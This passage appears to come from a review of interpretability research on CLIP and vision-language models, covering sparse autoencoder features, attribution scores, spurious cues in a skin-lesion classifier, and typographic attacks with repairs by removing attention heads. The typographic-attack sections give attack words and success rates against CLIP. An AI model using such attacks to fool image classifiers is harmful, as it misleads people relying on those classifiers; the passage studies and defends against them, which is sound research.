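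After this point, CLIP only normalises the token, multiplies it by a matrix and compares the result with the text vectors. No attention layer follows, so a feature here has no second-order effect and nothing later can compensate for its removal. However, the features don't show which neurons or attention heads wrote them into the token.

Dreyer and colleagues label a feature by collecting the images that activate it most, averaging their vectors from a separate model, MobileCLIP, and picking the class name whose text vector is closest to that average. They subtract the similarity to an empty text, so a name has to fit the images better than no name would. These labels are still based on the feature's inputs, not on its effect on any score.

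Some evidence suggests that learned features are easier to label than the units they replace. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that sparse autoencoders make single units in models such as CLIP respond more consistently to one concept. In ViT-L/14, Dreyer and colleagues counted 5,363 different labels among 17,455 features that were active often enough to examine, compared with fewer than 500 for the principal components of the same state.

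However, the class token in this model has only 1,024 coordinates, and so at most 1,024 principal components to label. Even with fewer than 500 labels, the components may average only slightly more than two per label, while the learned features average more than three. Most of the features also scored low on clarity, a measure of how alike their most activating images look. Clarity rose with activation (correlation 0.75), so the features that contribute most to CLIP's scores tend to be the clearer ones.

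### Alignment with a class

The simplest way to predict a feature's effect on a class is to ask what CLIP would output if the class token contained nothing else. Let $u_j$ be the vector that the final normalisation and projection produce from $\mathbf{v}_j$ alone. The logit lens score of feature $j$ for a class name with text vector $t$ is the cosine between the two:

$$\mathrm{LL}_j(t) = \frac{u_j \cdot t}{\|u_j\|\,\|t\|}.$$

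This score is the same for every image. It leaves out how active the feature is and what other features are present.

Activation × gradient includes both. If $y$ is CLIP's similarity score for the image and the class name, then

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} \;\approx\; y - y(a_j \leftarrow 0),$$

which is the estimate of zero-ablation from the opening section, applied to a learned feature instead of a neuron. Dreyer and colleagues derived how the two scores are related. Writing $u$ for the image vector, and assuming that the constant added during normalisation is negligible, they obtain

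$$R_j = a_j\, k_j \left(\mathrm{LL}_j(t) - y \cdot \cos(u_j, u)\right),$$

where $k_j$ is a positive factor that depends on the relative lengths of the vectors. The logit lens score appears inside the brackets, with a correction subtracted from it.

The correction comes from the fact that a cosine ignores length. More of a feature turns the image vector towards $u_j$, and whether that brings it closer to the text depends on where it was already pointing. Suppose that a feature has an alignment of 0.25 with "yacht", that the image's current score for "yacht" is 0.30, and that the feature's vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the image vector. The bracket is then

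$$0.25 - 0.30 \times 0.9 = 0.25 - 0.27 = -0.02.$$

The feature is clearly aligned with "yacht", but adding a little more of it lowers the score. A feature with an alignment of only 0.15 and a cosine of 0.2 with the image vector gets $0.15 - 0.06 = 0.09$, so it raises the score.

A feature can lower the score for "yacht" and still make "yacht" more likely to win. Suppose the closest competing class is "dog", with a score of 0.28 and an alignment of 0.10 with the first feature. The bracket for "dog" is $0.10 - 0.252 = -0.152$. The feature lowers the score for "dog" much more than the score for "yacht", so it widens the margin between them. When two classes are exactly tied, their corrections are equal and cancel, so the difference in logit lens scores alone gives the direction of the effect on the margin. The correction therefore matters more for explaining the size of one score than for predicting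 which of two close classes wins.

The formula is also exact only for small changes. Take the same feature and an image vector of length 1, and let the feature supply a part of that vector with length 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Removing it changes the score for "yacht" as follows:

| Length of the feature's part | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.002 | +0.002 |
| 0.3 | +0.006 | +0.003 |
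| 0.5 | +0.010 | −0.004 |

The prediction for the largest part is wrong even in direction. With 64 active features, few will supply half of an image vector, but an analyst would most want to remove the strongest ones.

### Deletion and insertion

Dreyer and colleagues tested the scores on 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each, using ViT-L/14. In the deletion test, they ranked an image's features, set the top ten to zero one after another, and recorded the similarity to the correct class name after each step. A good ranking makes the similarity fall early, which gives a small area under the curve. They ranked the features either separately for each image or by their average scores over the images of the class.

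With similarity in percent, a random order of the active features gave areas of 25.7 and 25.3 in the two versions. The logit lens gave 20.0 in both, as expected, since its scores are the same for every image. Integrated gradients, the path-averaging method behind conductance, gave 16.9 and 17.7 with ten steps. According to Dreyer and colleagues, activation × gradient made the similarity fall slightly further, and it needs about a tenth of the computation.

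The insertion test instead starts with all features at zero and restores them in order of importance, so a larger area is better. Random order reached 10.0 and integrated gradients 23.1, and Dreyer and colleagues again report the fastest recovery for activation × gradient. Multiplying the activation by the logit lens score, which leaves out the correction, worked about as well as the gradient methods for deletion but often did worse for insertion. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that alignment and the interactions between features matter more than activation when only a few features are present.

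Ranking features by activation alone beat random order in every test, with areas between 19 and 22. This is better than the GoogLeNet experiment in the opening section might suggest, since activation there was nearly useless for telling filters apart. But in ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, the most active features sometimes contributed nothing to the score or lowered it.

Activation × gradient beats its closest competitor only slightly, and not in every case. Across the CLIP models, integrated gradients generally did better when more features were deleted, probably because a gradient measured on the intact image becomes less informative as the image vector loses more of its parts. When Dreyer and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 random images instead of images of the class, every method that depends on reference images got much worse, and the logit lens came first. Most random images don't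 show the class, so their attributions mainly describe other things. Someone who has a class name but no pictures of the class may therefore do better with the logit lens.

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) also uses learned features and gradients, in this case to improve maps of the image regions that matter for a classification. The method combines them into a weight for each patch, then uses the weights to correct an existing attention-based map. This improved the maps on three measures of faithfulness, both in an ordinary vision transformer and in CLIP's ViT-B/32.

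### Does the deletion test favour gradients?

The deletion test sets activations to zero, which is the change that activation × gradient estimates. The logit lens was not designed to estimate this change, so its poor results are partly due to the choice of test. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with removing filters one at a time.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether two kinds of score predict the direction in which the answer's probability changes when a single learned feature in a language model is zero-ablated. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients gave the correct direction in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe fitted to how the feature's activation and the output vary together across prompts.

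Those rates are below the 50% expected from coin flips, probably because the probe reads only the last word position and so predicts no change for a feature that is active elsewhere in the text. This makes the probe a weak baseline, but Guo and colleagues also prove more generally that observed activations and outputs can't determine the effect of an intervention that moves the state in a direction in which it never varies naturally. Two networks can agree on every natural input and still respond differently to the intervention. The gradient supplies the missing information because it is computed from the network itself.

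The deletion test is a fair test of how well a method predicts the effect of setting features to zero, and gradients do well on it for a good reason. It gives weaker evidence that the top-ranked features matter more broadly, because it tracks only the similarity to one class name. Deleting ten features may lower the scores of rival classes just as much.

The gradient estimate is barely needed at the final class token, where so little computation remains that deleting each of the 64 active features and measuring the exact effect takes almost no compute. Gradients save substantial computation only in earlier layers, where self-repair and non-linear steps can make the estimate less accurate. The last-layer results don't show how much accuracy is lost in those earlier layers.

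### Features that nobody expected to matter

If a feature contributes strongly to a score but its most activating images match none of the expected concepts, the model is relying on something unexpected. Dreyer and colleagues look for such features by setting a minimum for relevance and a maximum for the match with known labels, then inspecting the features that meet both conditions.

The search of ViT-L/14 used activation as a stand-in for relevance, because activation doesn't depend on a class name. It looked for strongly active features that matched no name in ImageNet-21k, a much larger list of ImageNet classes. The results included features for clip art, video-game renderings, US states, watermarks and car logos. These finds are useful, but a feature can fail to match simply because the list has no name for its concept, as with clip art. High activation also doesn't guarantee influence,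 so the search shows what CLIP represents more clearly than what it uses for a given class.

A second search concentrates on mistakes. For every ImageNet class, Dreyer and colleagues computed each feature's relevance on about 200 images of the class and recorded the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$. They then took images of other classes that CLIP nevertheless gave a high score for this class name, and calculated

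$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

A value above 3 means that the feature contributes far more to the score than it does on genuine examples. If its relevance for "crane" averages 0.004 on pictures of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.002, a relevance of 0.012 on another picture gives $z = 4$. The picture might show a building site, where a feature for lifting machinery raises the score for "crane".

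The researchers then reviewed the flagged features by hand. In ViT-B/16 they identified 76 cases involving words with several meanings, such as "crane", and 78 involving compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", where a picture can match one part of the name without showing the animal. Another 57 came from misleading correlations between a class and something else in the image, and 21 came from written words.

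The first two groups show why it is hard to predict a feature's effect from its label, even when the label is correct. "Construction crane" accurately describes what activates the feature, but the feature affects the class "crane" because the text encoder gives a single vector to a word with two meanings. If the user had typed a longer description, the same feature might have had little influence.

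Dreyer and colleagues tested this by changing the text. They measured the AUC for separating true images of a class from the misleading ones and recorded the change:

| Kind of mistake | Sentence template added | Longer class description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Misleading correlations | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

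Longer descriptions helped with ambiguous names, as the explanation predicts, but made no difference to misleading correlations, which don't depend on the name. A linear classifier trained on labelled image vectors handled the ambiguous cases much better than CLIP's text vectors did, because it doesn't use the class name, but it was more vulnerable to accidental patterns in its training images.

These comparisons support the four categories of mistake, but they don't test individual features. For each flagged feature, one would still want to set it to zero on the misleading images and check whether the false score falls below the scores for genuine examples.

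### Redness in a skin-lesion classifier

The skin-lesion study also changes the suspected cue and corrects the classifier. Dreyer and colleagues used image vectors from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for photographs of skin, to train a linear classifier to separate melanoma from other lesions. They used 3,629 melanoma images and 4,000 others from a public collection. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on skin images and computed which features contributed most to the classifier's output.

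Two of the most influential features for the answer "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink tint in the image, with average contributions of 4.9% and 2.8%. If the classifier uses redness as evidence that a lesion is harmless, making images redder should lower its accuracy on melanomas and raise its accuracy on other lesions. Making the images redder lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

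To reduce this dependence, the researchers estimated a direction for redness from feature 2703. They averaged the image vectors of non-melanoma images on which the feature was strongly active, subtracted the average for images on which it was weakly active, and called the difference $u_{\text{red}}$. While training a new classifier, they moved every image vector a random distance along this direction:

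$$x' = x + 0.5\,(p - 0.5)\,u_{\text{red}},$$

with $p$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Because the shifts are unrelated to the diagnosis, the classifier gains little from relying on that direction.

| Effect of making images redder | Original classifier | Corrected classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy on melanoma, in points | 20.6 ± 2.1 | 5.1 ± 2.0 |

The correction removed about three quarters of the loss. Both red features also became less relevant, and feature 2703 now counted slightly in favour of melanoma, which Dreyer and colleagues consider valid if the redness belongs to the lesion itself. But reddening the images still lowered accuracy on melanoma, so either other features must cause the rest of the effect, or the edit must change something besides the tint these features respond to.

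The attribution correctly predicted the classifier's behaviour here, including the direction of the change. But the test changed the whole photograph, as pasting in the igloo did, so it is stronger evidence that redness matters than of how much any one feature contributes.

That share also depends on measuring activation from zero. Feature 2703 had an average activation of 1.17, with a standard deviation of 0.65, so activation × gradient mixes the effect of an image being unusually red with a constant contribution that every typical image receives.

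### Removing concepts by name

An autoencoder first learns its directions and leaves the labelling for later. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, start from the names. They took 4,751 phrases that a language model had written about ImageNet's classes, such as "large wings", and used the phrases' text vectors as the starting columns of a matrix $A$. With $v$ for the image vector and $t$ for the vector of the class name, both of length 1, the class score becomes

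$$f = \sum_j (vA)_j\,(tA)_j,$$

so every concept makes a separate contribution to it. Training adjusts $A$ to reproduce CLIP's scores while keeping each column close to its phrase.

Ozdemir and colleagues then removed the ten largest contributions to a score and checked whether the predicted class changed, using 5,000 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Removing only the largest contribution changed 5.9% of the predictions. Removing all ten changed 16.9%, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten concepts at random. They regard this difference as evidence that CLIP causally uses these directions.

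However, the experiment subtracts terms from the sum $f$, which is a model of CLIP's scores, rather than intervening on CLIP itself. The score therefore drops by exactly the total of the removed terms, and removing the ten largest has to lower it more than removing ten random ones. The number of changed predictions is more informative, since it depends on how close the rival classes were. But even before anything is removed, the model disagrees with CLIP about 7% of the time on these 100 classes and about 28% of the time on all 1,000. The experiment also lowers only the score of the class in question. Removing a concept such as "large wings" from the whole model would lower the scores of other birds too, and might well change fewer predictions.

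The names may also no longer fit the columns. After training, the cosine between a column and its own phrase averaged 0.65, while the cosine between two different phrases averaged 0.69 before training. On average, the columns therefore ended up about as far from their own phrases as different phrases were from each other. The names could still fit if training mainly changed the large component that all CLIP text vectors share. Ozdemir and colleagues retrieved the images that most activated some of the concepts, and the examples they show match the names.

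Even taking the results at face value, 83% of the predictions did not change when their ten most important concepts were removed. The average image had 490 concepts with a contribution above 0.01, so ten is a small share of the total. Even if a short list of top concepts correctly includes the largest contributions, it can be a poor guide to what would change the prediction.

### Are learned features necessary?

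*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that replacing CLIP's final class token with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually lowers zero-shot accuracy. The leftover $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ in the first formula of this section therefore contains information that CLIP uses but no feature label describes. An autoencoder can also split one concept across several features, so removing one of them leaves most of the concept in place.

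Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether such features are needed. They looked for the smallest set of units that controls whether Llama 3.1 8B continues a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. They tested whether the model still preferred the right verb when everything outside the set was mean-ablated, and whether it lost that preference when only the set was mean-ablated. About 200 ordinary MLP neurons did almost perfectly on both tests, and sets of learned features were no smaller.

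Arora and colleagues trace the advantage of learned features in earlier comparisons to two choices. One is what researchers counted as a neuron. Many had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of its hidden values, which made the necessary sets about 100 times larger. The non-linearity acts on each hidden value separately, which encourages concepts to align with single values during training, but no similar operation acts on the output coordinates.

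The other choice is the attribution method. With integrated gradients, the sets of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than the sets of learned features. The difference disappeared with RelP, which treats the network as linear around each input by holding the non-linear factors at their current values during the backward pass. Some of the neurons' apparent disadvantage therefore came from failing to identify the right ones.

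This result doesn't carry over directly to the features in CLIP's class token. Like MLP outputs, that token's coordinates have no non-linearity acting on each one separately, so the learned features replace units that were already poor candidates for analysis. A comparison with CLIP's real MLP neurons would have to use earlier layers. Even a small set of neurons that controls one grammatical choice may be hard to describe, because a neuron can be both necessary for a task and polysemantic.

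Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how precisely changing single units steers CLIP's output. They found that 10% to 15% of units were steerable, whether they were neurons or learned features. The autoencoders added thousands of steerable features because they contain far more units, not because a larger share of them was steerable. Suppressing selected features worked best in CLIP's middle layers, before the final class token that Dreyer and colleagues analysed.

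## Written words that mislead CLIP, and the components responsible

Dreyer and colleagues found 21 cases in which writing in an image had misled CLIP. Typographic attacks exploit this weakness deliberately. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the word "iPod" appears eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP classifies the picture as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. Because the error is easy to produce and measure, researchers can test whether neuron labels predict it and whether it disappears when they remove the components that seem responsible.

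*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM on which misleading words lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. Computer-generated text had much the same effect there as handwriting. This matters because most of the experiments below use generated text.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and to words

Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in RN50x4, a CLIP model. Some neurons in this layer, which the researchers call multimodal, respond to a concept in several forms. One is active on photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the written word "spider". The researchers inspected 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% interpretable and another 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts.

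OpenAI, which announced the work in 2021, describes neuron 1330 as a finance neuron. It responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Writing "$$$" on a photograph of a dog should therefore activate the neuron and push CLIP's answer towards "piggy bank". OpenAI reports that CLIP can misclassify such a photograph as a piggy bank.

Predicting how a neuron changes a classifier's output requires knowing which classes the neuron supports, as well as the concept it responds to. To find which neurons support each ImageNet class, Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the layer's activations and limited it to about three neurons per class. Even with this limit, the correct class was among the classifier's top five answers for 56.4% of images.

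For zero-shot classification, they approximated CLIP's score by ignoring where things are in the image:

$$s(x, t) = \frac{x^{\top} W t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}.$$

Here $x$ holds the activations of the layer's neurons, $t$ is the text vector and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given text, $Wt$ gives each neuron a weight, much like the fixed weights from neurons to classes in the last layer of ResNet-50.

Goh and colleagues used these weights to work out which neurons contribute to words for emotions. "Bored", for example, combines a neuron for relaxation with one for grumpiness. For each combination they published, they raised the top neuron's activation while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for the emotion word rose every time. This confirms the predicted direction of the effect, but a result on a blank image is little evidence of how much the neuron affects the score for an ordinary photograph.

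### Which attacks did the labels predict?

Goh and colleagues measured how often typographic attacks succeed by writing a word at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the top answer to the target class. They attacked a linear classifier on CLIP's activations that classified 74.2% of the unaltered images correctly.

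| Text written on the image | Target class | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | Trying short class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

Three of these texts came from neurons that respond both to particular writing and to the target class. None of the three is part of a class name, so a search through class names would have missed them. But anyone who knows that cats meow could have suggested that word without looking at a neuron. Comparing these texts with words chosen from general knowledge would show what the neurons added, as the comparison with similar words did for Gandelsman and colleagues' attacks. It would also help to know how many neurons led to attacks that failed.

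The labels did not indicate how well each attack would work. The neuron used in the "trash" attack has the less specific label, since it responds to necklaces as well as waste containers, yet that attack succeeded more than twice as often as the "$$$" attack.

The labels also did not reveal the general weakness. According to Goh and colleagues' contribution notes, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed typographic attacks after the discovery that it was using text to classify images. After observing this behaviour, the researchers used the neurons to help choose particular words for the attacks.

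The attacks also don't isolate the finance neuron's effect, because eight copies of "$$$" change the activity of many neurons. Separating their effects would require activation patching, as with the igloo pasted into a corridor.

### Removing units described as text detectors

MILAN, the network that writes descriptions of neurons, provided an early test of whether such descriptions can help repair a classifier. In 2022, its developers trained an image classifier on pictures in which written text was correlated with the class, so the classifier learned to rely on the text. They then used MILAN's descriptions to find text-sensitive neurons and deleted some of them, which made the classifier more robust to misleading text.

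Unlike in Bau and colleagues' ski-resort experiment, the labels came first here. The researchers used them to choose which neurons to remove, and removing those neurons changed the output as expected. However, the researchers had planted the cue themselves, so they already knew that the classifier depended on text.

The same approach is harder to apply to CLIP because its multimodal neurons respond to both writing and pictures. Deleting the finance neuron might weaken an attack that uses "$$$", but it would presumably also make real piggy banks harder to recognise. A repair therefore has to remove only the contribution of the writing.

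### Choosing components by their effect

Shah and colleagues used COAR's estimates of component effects, rather than labels, to find components of CLIP's ViT-B/16 that lower the margin of the correct class on attacked images but not on clean ones. For the test, they combined 180 images of household objects with misleading words such as "taxi", "twitter" and "EU". CLIP classified 95% of the clean images correctly, but only 51% with computer-generated words and 54% with real written ones.

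The components were selected using 15 pairs of images (25 according to the paper's appendix), one with generated text and one without. Setting 300 of the 82,944 components to zero raised accuracy on held-out images with generated text from 51% to 89%. Accuracy on images with real writing rose from 54% to 86%, although none of the images used for selection contained real writing. The edit did not affect accuracy on clean images.

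The edit transfers to real writing, which is good evidence that it does more than suppress the look of the generated text. The edited components are weight rows, not neurons. Editing a small set of rows is enough for a large repair, but the result doesn't show what each row responds to or whether any single neuron encodes the written word.

### Where the written word reaches the class token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, instead looked for where information about written words enters CLIP's class token. They studied five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. In their main dataset, ImageNet-100-Typo, each image has the name of a wrong class written at a random position.

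Each layer had two linear probes trained on the class token, one to identify the object and another to identify the written word. The object probes improved gradually with depth. The word probes did poorly in the first half of the network and then improved abruptly, with over 99% accuracy at the last layer of every model. Attention layers made both the object and the word easier to identify from the class token, while MLP layers tended to make them harder to identify.

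A probe alone can't show that CLIP uses this information, so Hufe and colleagues next looked for attention heads that might carry it. They placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where each head's attention goes. If $A_{h,j}(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to image patch $j$ through head $h$, the head's score is

$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} A_{h,j}(x)}{\sum_j A_{h,j}(x)}.$$

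The sums over $j$ exclude the class token's attention to itself. For example, if 0.6 of a head's attention on one image goes to the class token, 0.3 to patches with text and 0.1 to other patches, the image adds $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$ to the head's score. Most heads showed no preference for text, but a few in the second half of the network had much higher scores. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers that contain these heads.

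The repair tests the heads in order of their scores. It marks a head for removal if zeroing the head's contribution to the class token raises accuracy on attacked images, and otherwise skips it. It stops when accuracy on clean images would fall by one percentage point or more, or after ten skips in a row. It does not change the heads' contributions to the patch tokens.

The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-100. For comparison, it includes a repair that uses separate software to find text, then blurs it before CLIP processes the image.

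| Model | Heads removed | Attacked, original model | Attacked, heads removed | Attacked, text blurred | Clean, before and after removing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 → 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 → 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 → 84.7 |

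Blurring the words gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy CLIP could regain if they had no influence. Removing the heads achieves 92% of the gain from blurring in ViT-B but only 67% in ViT-G. Doing both gives about the same accuracy as blurring alone, which fits the idea that the heads mainly transmit information about the writing.

The repair also worked in a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Adding misleading words to the images lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%. Removing heads raised accuracy on those images to 81.4% and slightly raised accuracy on the clean images.

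### Turning the heads up and down

Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' attention gradually, which gives stronger evidence of the heads' role than the ablation alone. They set the class token's attention to itself to a value $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to the patches so that the total stayed at 1. In the example above, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.4 increases attention to the text from 0.3 to 0.45 and attention to the other patches from 0.1 to 0.15. At $\alpha = 1$, the class token gives no attention to the patches.

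Attacks on ImageNet-100-Typo became less effective as $\alpha$ rose and more effective as it fell. This smooth change in both directions is harder to attribute to general damage to the model than an improvement after ablation is. Such damage could conceivably produce an improvement if it happened to affect the written word more than the object.

One head seems to adjust its attention in a similar way. Head 5 in layer 6 of ViT-B, which has the model's highest score for attention to text, attends more to patches when an image contains writing. Its total attention to the patches separated attacked from ordinary images with an AUC of 0.887. When Hufe and colleagues inspected the ordinary images on which this attention was high, they found watermarks and copyright tags. Some of the apparent false positives were therefore correct detections of text that the dataset's labels didn't record.

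A linear classifier achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the same task, but it had learned superficial signs of the artificial text and classified many images with real writing as having no text. The head's response was closer to the concept, although the classifier would seem to be the better text detector if judged by accuracy on this dataset.

### Why heads rather than neurons?

One reason to look at attention heads is that only attention can move information from the image patches into the class token, which starts with no information about the image. An MLP can make information already in the class token easier or harder to read, but it can't bring in information about a written word from the patches.

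For the same reason, the probe results don't show that MLP neurons are unimportant. Attention layers were certain from the start to add the written word to the class token, but neurons could still help turn letter shapes into a representation of the word on the patch tokens before a head transmits it. Gandelsman and colleagues' second-order effects measure this kind of route. Removing the head would stop the error even if neurons had done most of the word recognition.

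Hufe and colleagues searched only among attention heads, so they did not compare them with sets of neurons. A fair comparison would search both kinds of component, require the same accuracy on clean images, and measure which set corrects more misclassifications of attacked images.

Heads have a practical advantage over multimodal neurons because some heads attend mainly to text, while a multimodal neuron responds to both the written word and the object. Removing a head that carries information about a word to the class token does little harm to object recognition. Some concepts may also have no dedicated neuron. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but it found no "San Francisco" neuron, nor a simple combination of neurons such as "California" and "city".

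### What a successful repair proves

The two CLIP repairs removed very different parts of the model but raised accuracy on real written attacks by almost the same amount. Removing eight heads from Hufe and colleagues' ViT-B raised accuracy from 53.9% to 85.0%, and removing 300 weight rows from Shah and colleagues' ViT-B/16 raised it from 54% to 86%. Both groups used the same collection of 180 images, but the comparison isn't exact because the two models have different weights and Shah and colleagues held some images out for testing.

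In a model of this size, each head has 192 weight rows that compute its queries, keys and values, so eight heads have 1,536. The 300 rows may lie partly inside such heads, or they may interrupt the same process at an earlier or later step. A successful repair shows that removing one set of components is enough to suppress the behaviour, but not that this is the only such set or that the behaviour is located only there. Blurring the text also suppresses the behaviour, without changing any component.

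Both methods also chose their components partly by how well removing them would repair attacked images, so some improvement on similar images was expected. The edits worked on new kinds of image too, which is stronger evidence. Hufe and colleagues selected heads on ImageNet-100, and removing those heads raised accuracy on attacked photographs of food by 20 to 29 percentage points.

Removing heads sometimes helped much less. In ViT-L, removing 29 heads raised accuracy on the 180-image collection by only 10 points, to 60.6%. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that learns an extra token to place before the class names, reached 82.8% with the same model. ViT-L can therefore classify most of these images correctly, and the remaining components probably still passed on information about the written words.

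A test of word recognition supports the same conclusion. Hufe and colleagues tested whether the models could choose the word shown in an image from a short list. Removing the heads that supposedly read words lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% in ViT-B and from 74.8% to 54.5% in ViT-bigG, so the largest model could still recognise more than half of the words. The loss also makes the repaired models unsuitable for tasks where written words are useful.

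The heads may also do more than transmit writing, in which case labels such as "typographic head" are incomplete. ViT-L lost 1.7 points on clean photographs of aircraft and 1.2 on those of food. Some of this drop could still come from losing useful text, since aircraft often carry an airline's name, but the averages aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Shah and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much locating a behaviour helps with editing it. In some language-model experiments, finding where a model stores a fact did not necessarily help to change it. The CLIP repairs are more encouraging, but an edit can work even if the description of the edited components is inaccurate.

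### Heads selected without class labels

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a prediction, because it selects heads before measuring whether removing them improves classification. It examines both how much attention a head gives to a text patch and what content the head takes from it.

They choose a direction in the head's output space and calculate how strongly each patch would contribute along it. If $A_j$ is the attention to patch $j$ and $V_j$ is that patch's value along the direction, the head's output along the direction is $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$. The effect of slightly increasing the attention score $s_j$, before the scores are normalised to add up to 1, is

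$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F).$$

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a text patch and a dog patch. If the patches' values are 2 and 0, then $F = 1$, so the text patch scores $0.5 \times (2-1) = 0.5$ and the dog patch scores −0.5. If both values are 1, both scores are zero, although half of the head's attention still goes to the text. Hufe and colleagues' attention score would be the same in both cases.

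The method tests many random directions in each head to find those that depend on text patches. Random sampling is more practical here than in the full internal state because a head's output has far fewer dimensions and less interfering information. Liu and colleagues then suppress the heads with the highest text scores. They report better robustness than both supervised and training-free defences.

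In a second paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) replaced the random directions with features learned by a model related to a sparse autoencoder, which processes each head separately. To find heads that respond to writing, they combined a normalised version of the text score with the clarity measure that Dreyer and colleagues used. The top images for a feature that responds to objects tend to be similar, but those for a feature that responds to writing can have little in common except similar letters. One such writing feature groups images containing "Tamron" and "Tabor".

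Low clarity alone doesn't identify a text feature, because a polysemantic feature would also have dissimilar top images. The text score helps separate the two by measuring whether more attention to the written patches would strengthen the feature.

Suppressing the selected heads improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% across five CLIP variants and four benchmarks, with a loss of up to 1% on clean images. Because the selection uses no object labels, this result is better evidence than Hufe and colleagues' search that a head's response to writing predicts the effect of suppressing it. It is less certain that heads are the right unit, because Liu and colleagues' comparison of features learned for each head with features learned for all heads together doesn't include MLP neurons.

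They also tried to reduce the cost on clean images by suppressing a head only when it is unusually active. They measure the length $\varphi$ of the vector that the head adds to the class token, and its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on images without text. The head stays on unless

$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta.$$

With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 3, this version would switch off a head that adds a vector of length 4, but not one that adds a vector of length 3. According to Liu and colleagues, it keeps the protection with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

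These repairs keep the written word out of the class token, but it remains in the patch tokens, which many vision-language models use directly to answer questions about an image. Hufe and colleagues warn that their repair may help less in such models. For these models, Liu and colleagues set the selected heads' outputs to zero on the patch tokens as well, and report large gains in answering questions about attacked images.

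## Neurons in vision-language models that answer in words

Vision-language models such as LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL write their own answers, one word or part of a word at a time, whereas CLIP can only score texts that someone supplies. Predicting what a neuron changes is harder in models that write their answers, because the output can be any text, including nonsense.

### How an image reaches the language model

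An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into patch tokens, and a connecting module converts these into vectors that a language model can take as input. LLaVA uses a small projector for this, while InstructBLIP uses a Q-Former, a small transformer in which learned query vectors collect information from the patches through attention. The language model receives these vectors and the user's question. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (here, a word or part of a word), outputs one token, adds it to the input and repeats.

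The language model layers that process image information are also used to produce grammar and follow instructions, so an ablation there can damage much more than one concept. Suppose a model describes a photograph as "a dog on a sofa", and the word "dog" disappears after an ablation. If the new answer is "an animal on a sofa", the model may have lost the concept of a dog. If it is "a plate of food", the model still writes fluently but no longer describes the image. If it is a row of commas, the model can no longer write. The probability of "dog" could fall by the same amount in all three cases.

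A scene classifier always outputs one of its 365 classes, so researchers could use accuracy on the other classes as a control in per-class ablation. With a model that answers in words, they also have to check that it still produces usable text after ablation.

### Neurons that turn image content into words

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a model whose language part had never been trained on images. It combines GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and BEIT, an image encoder trained without text. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, converts BEIT's 196 patch tokens into input vectors for GPT-J. The prompt "A picture of" follows these vectors, and GPT-J completes the caption.

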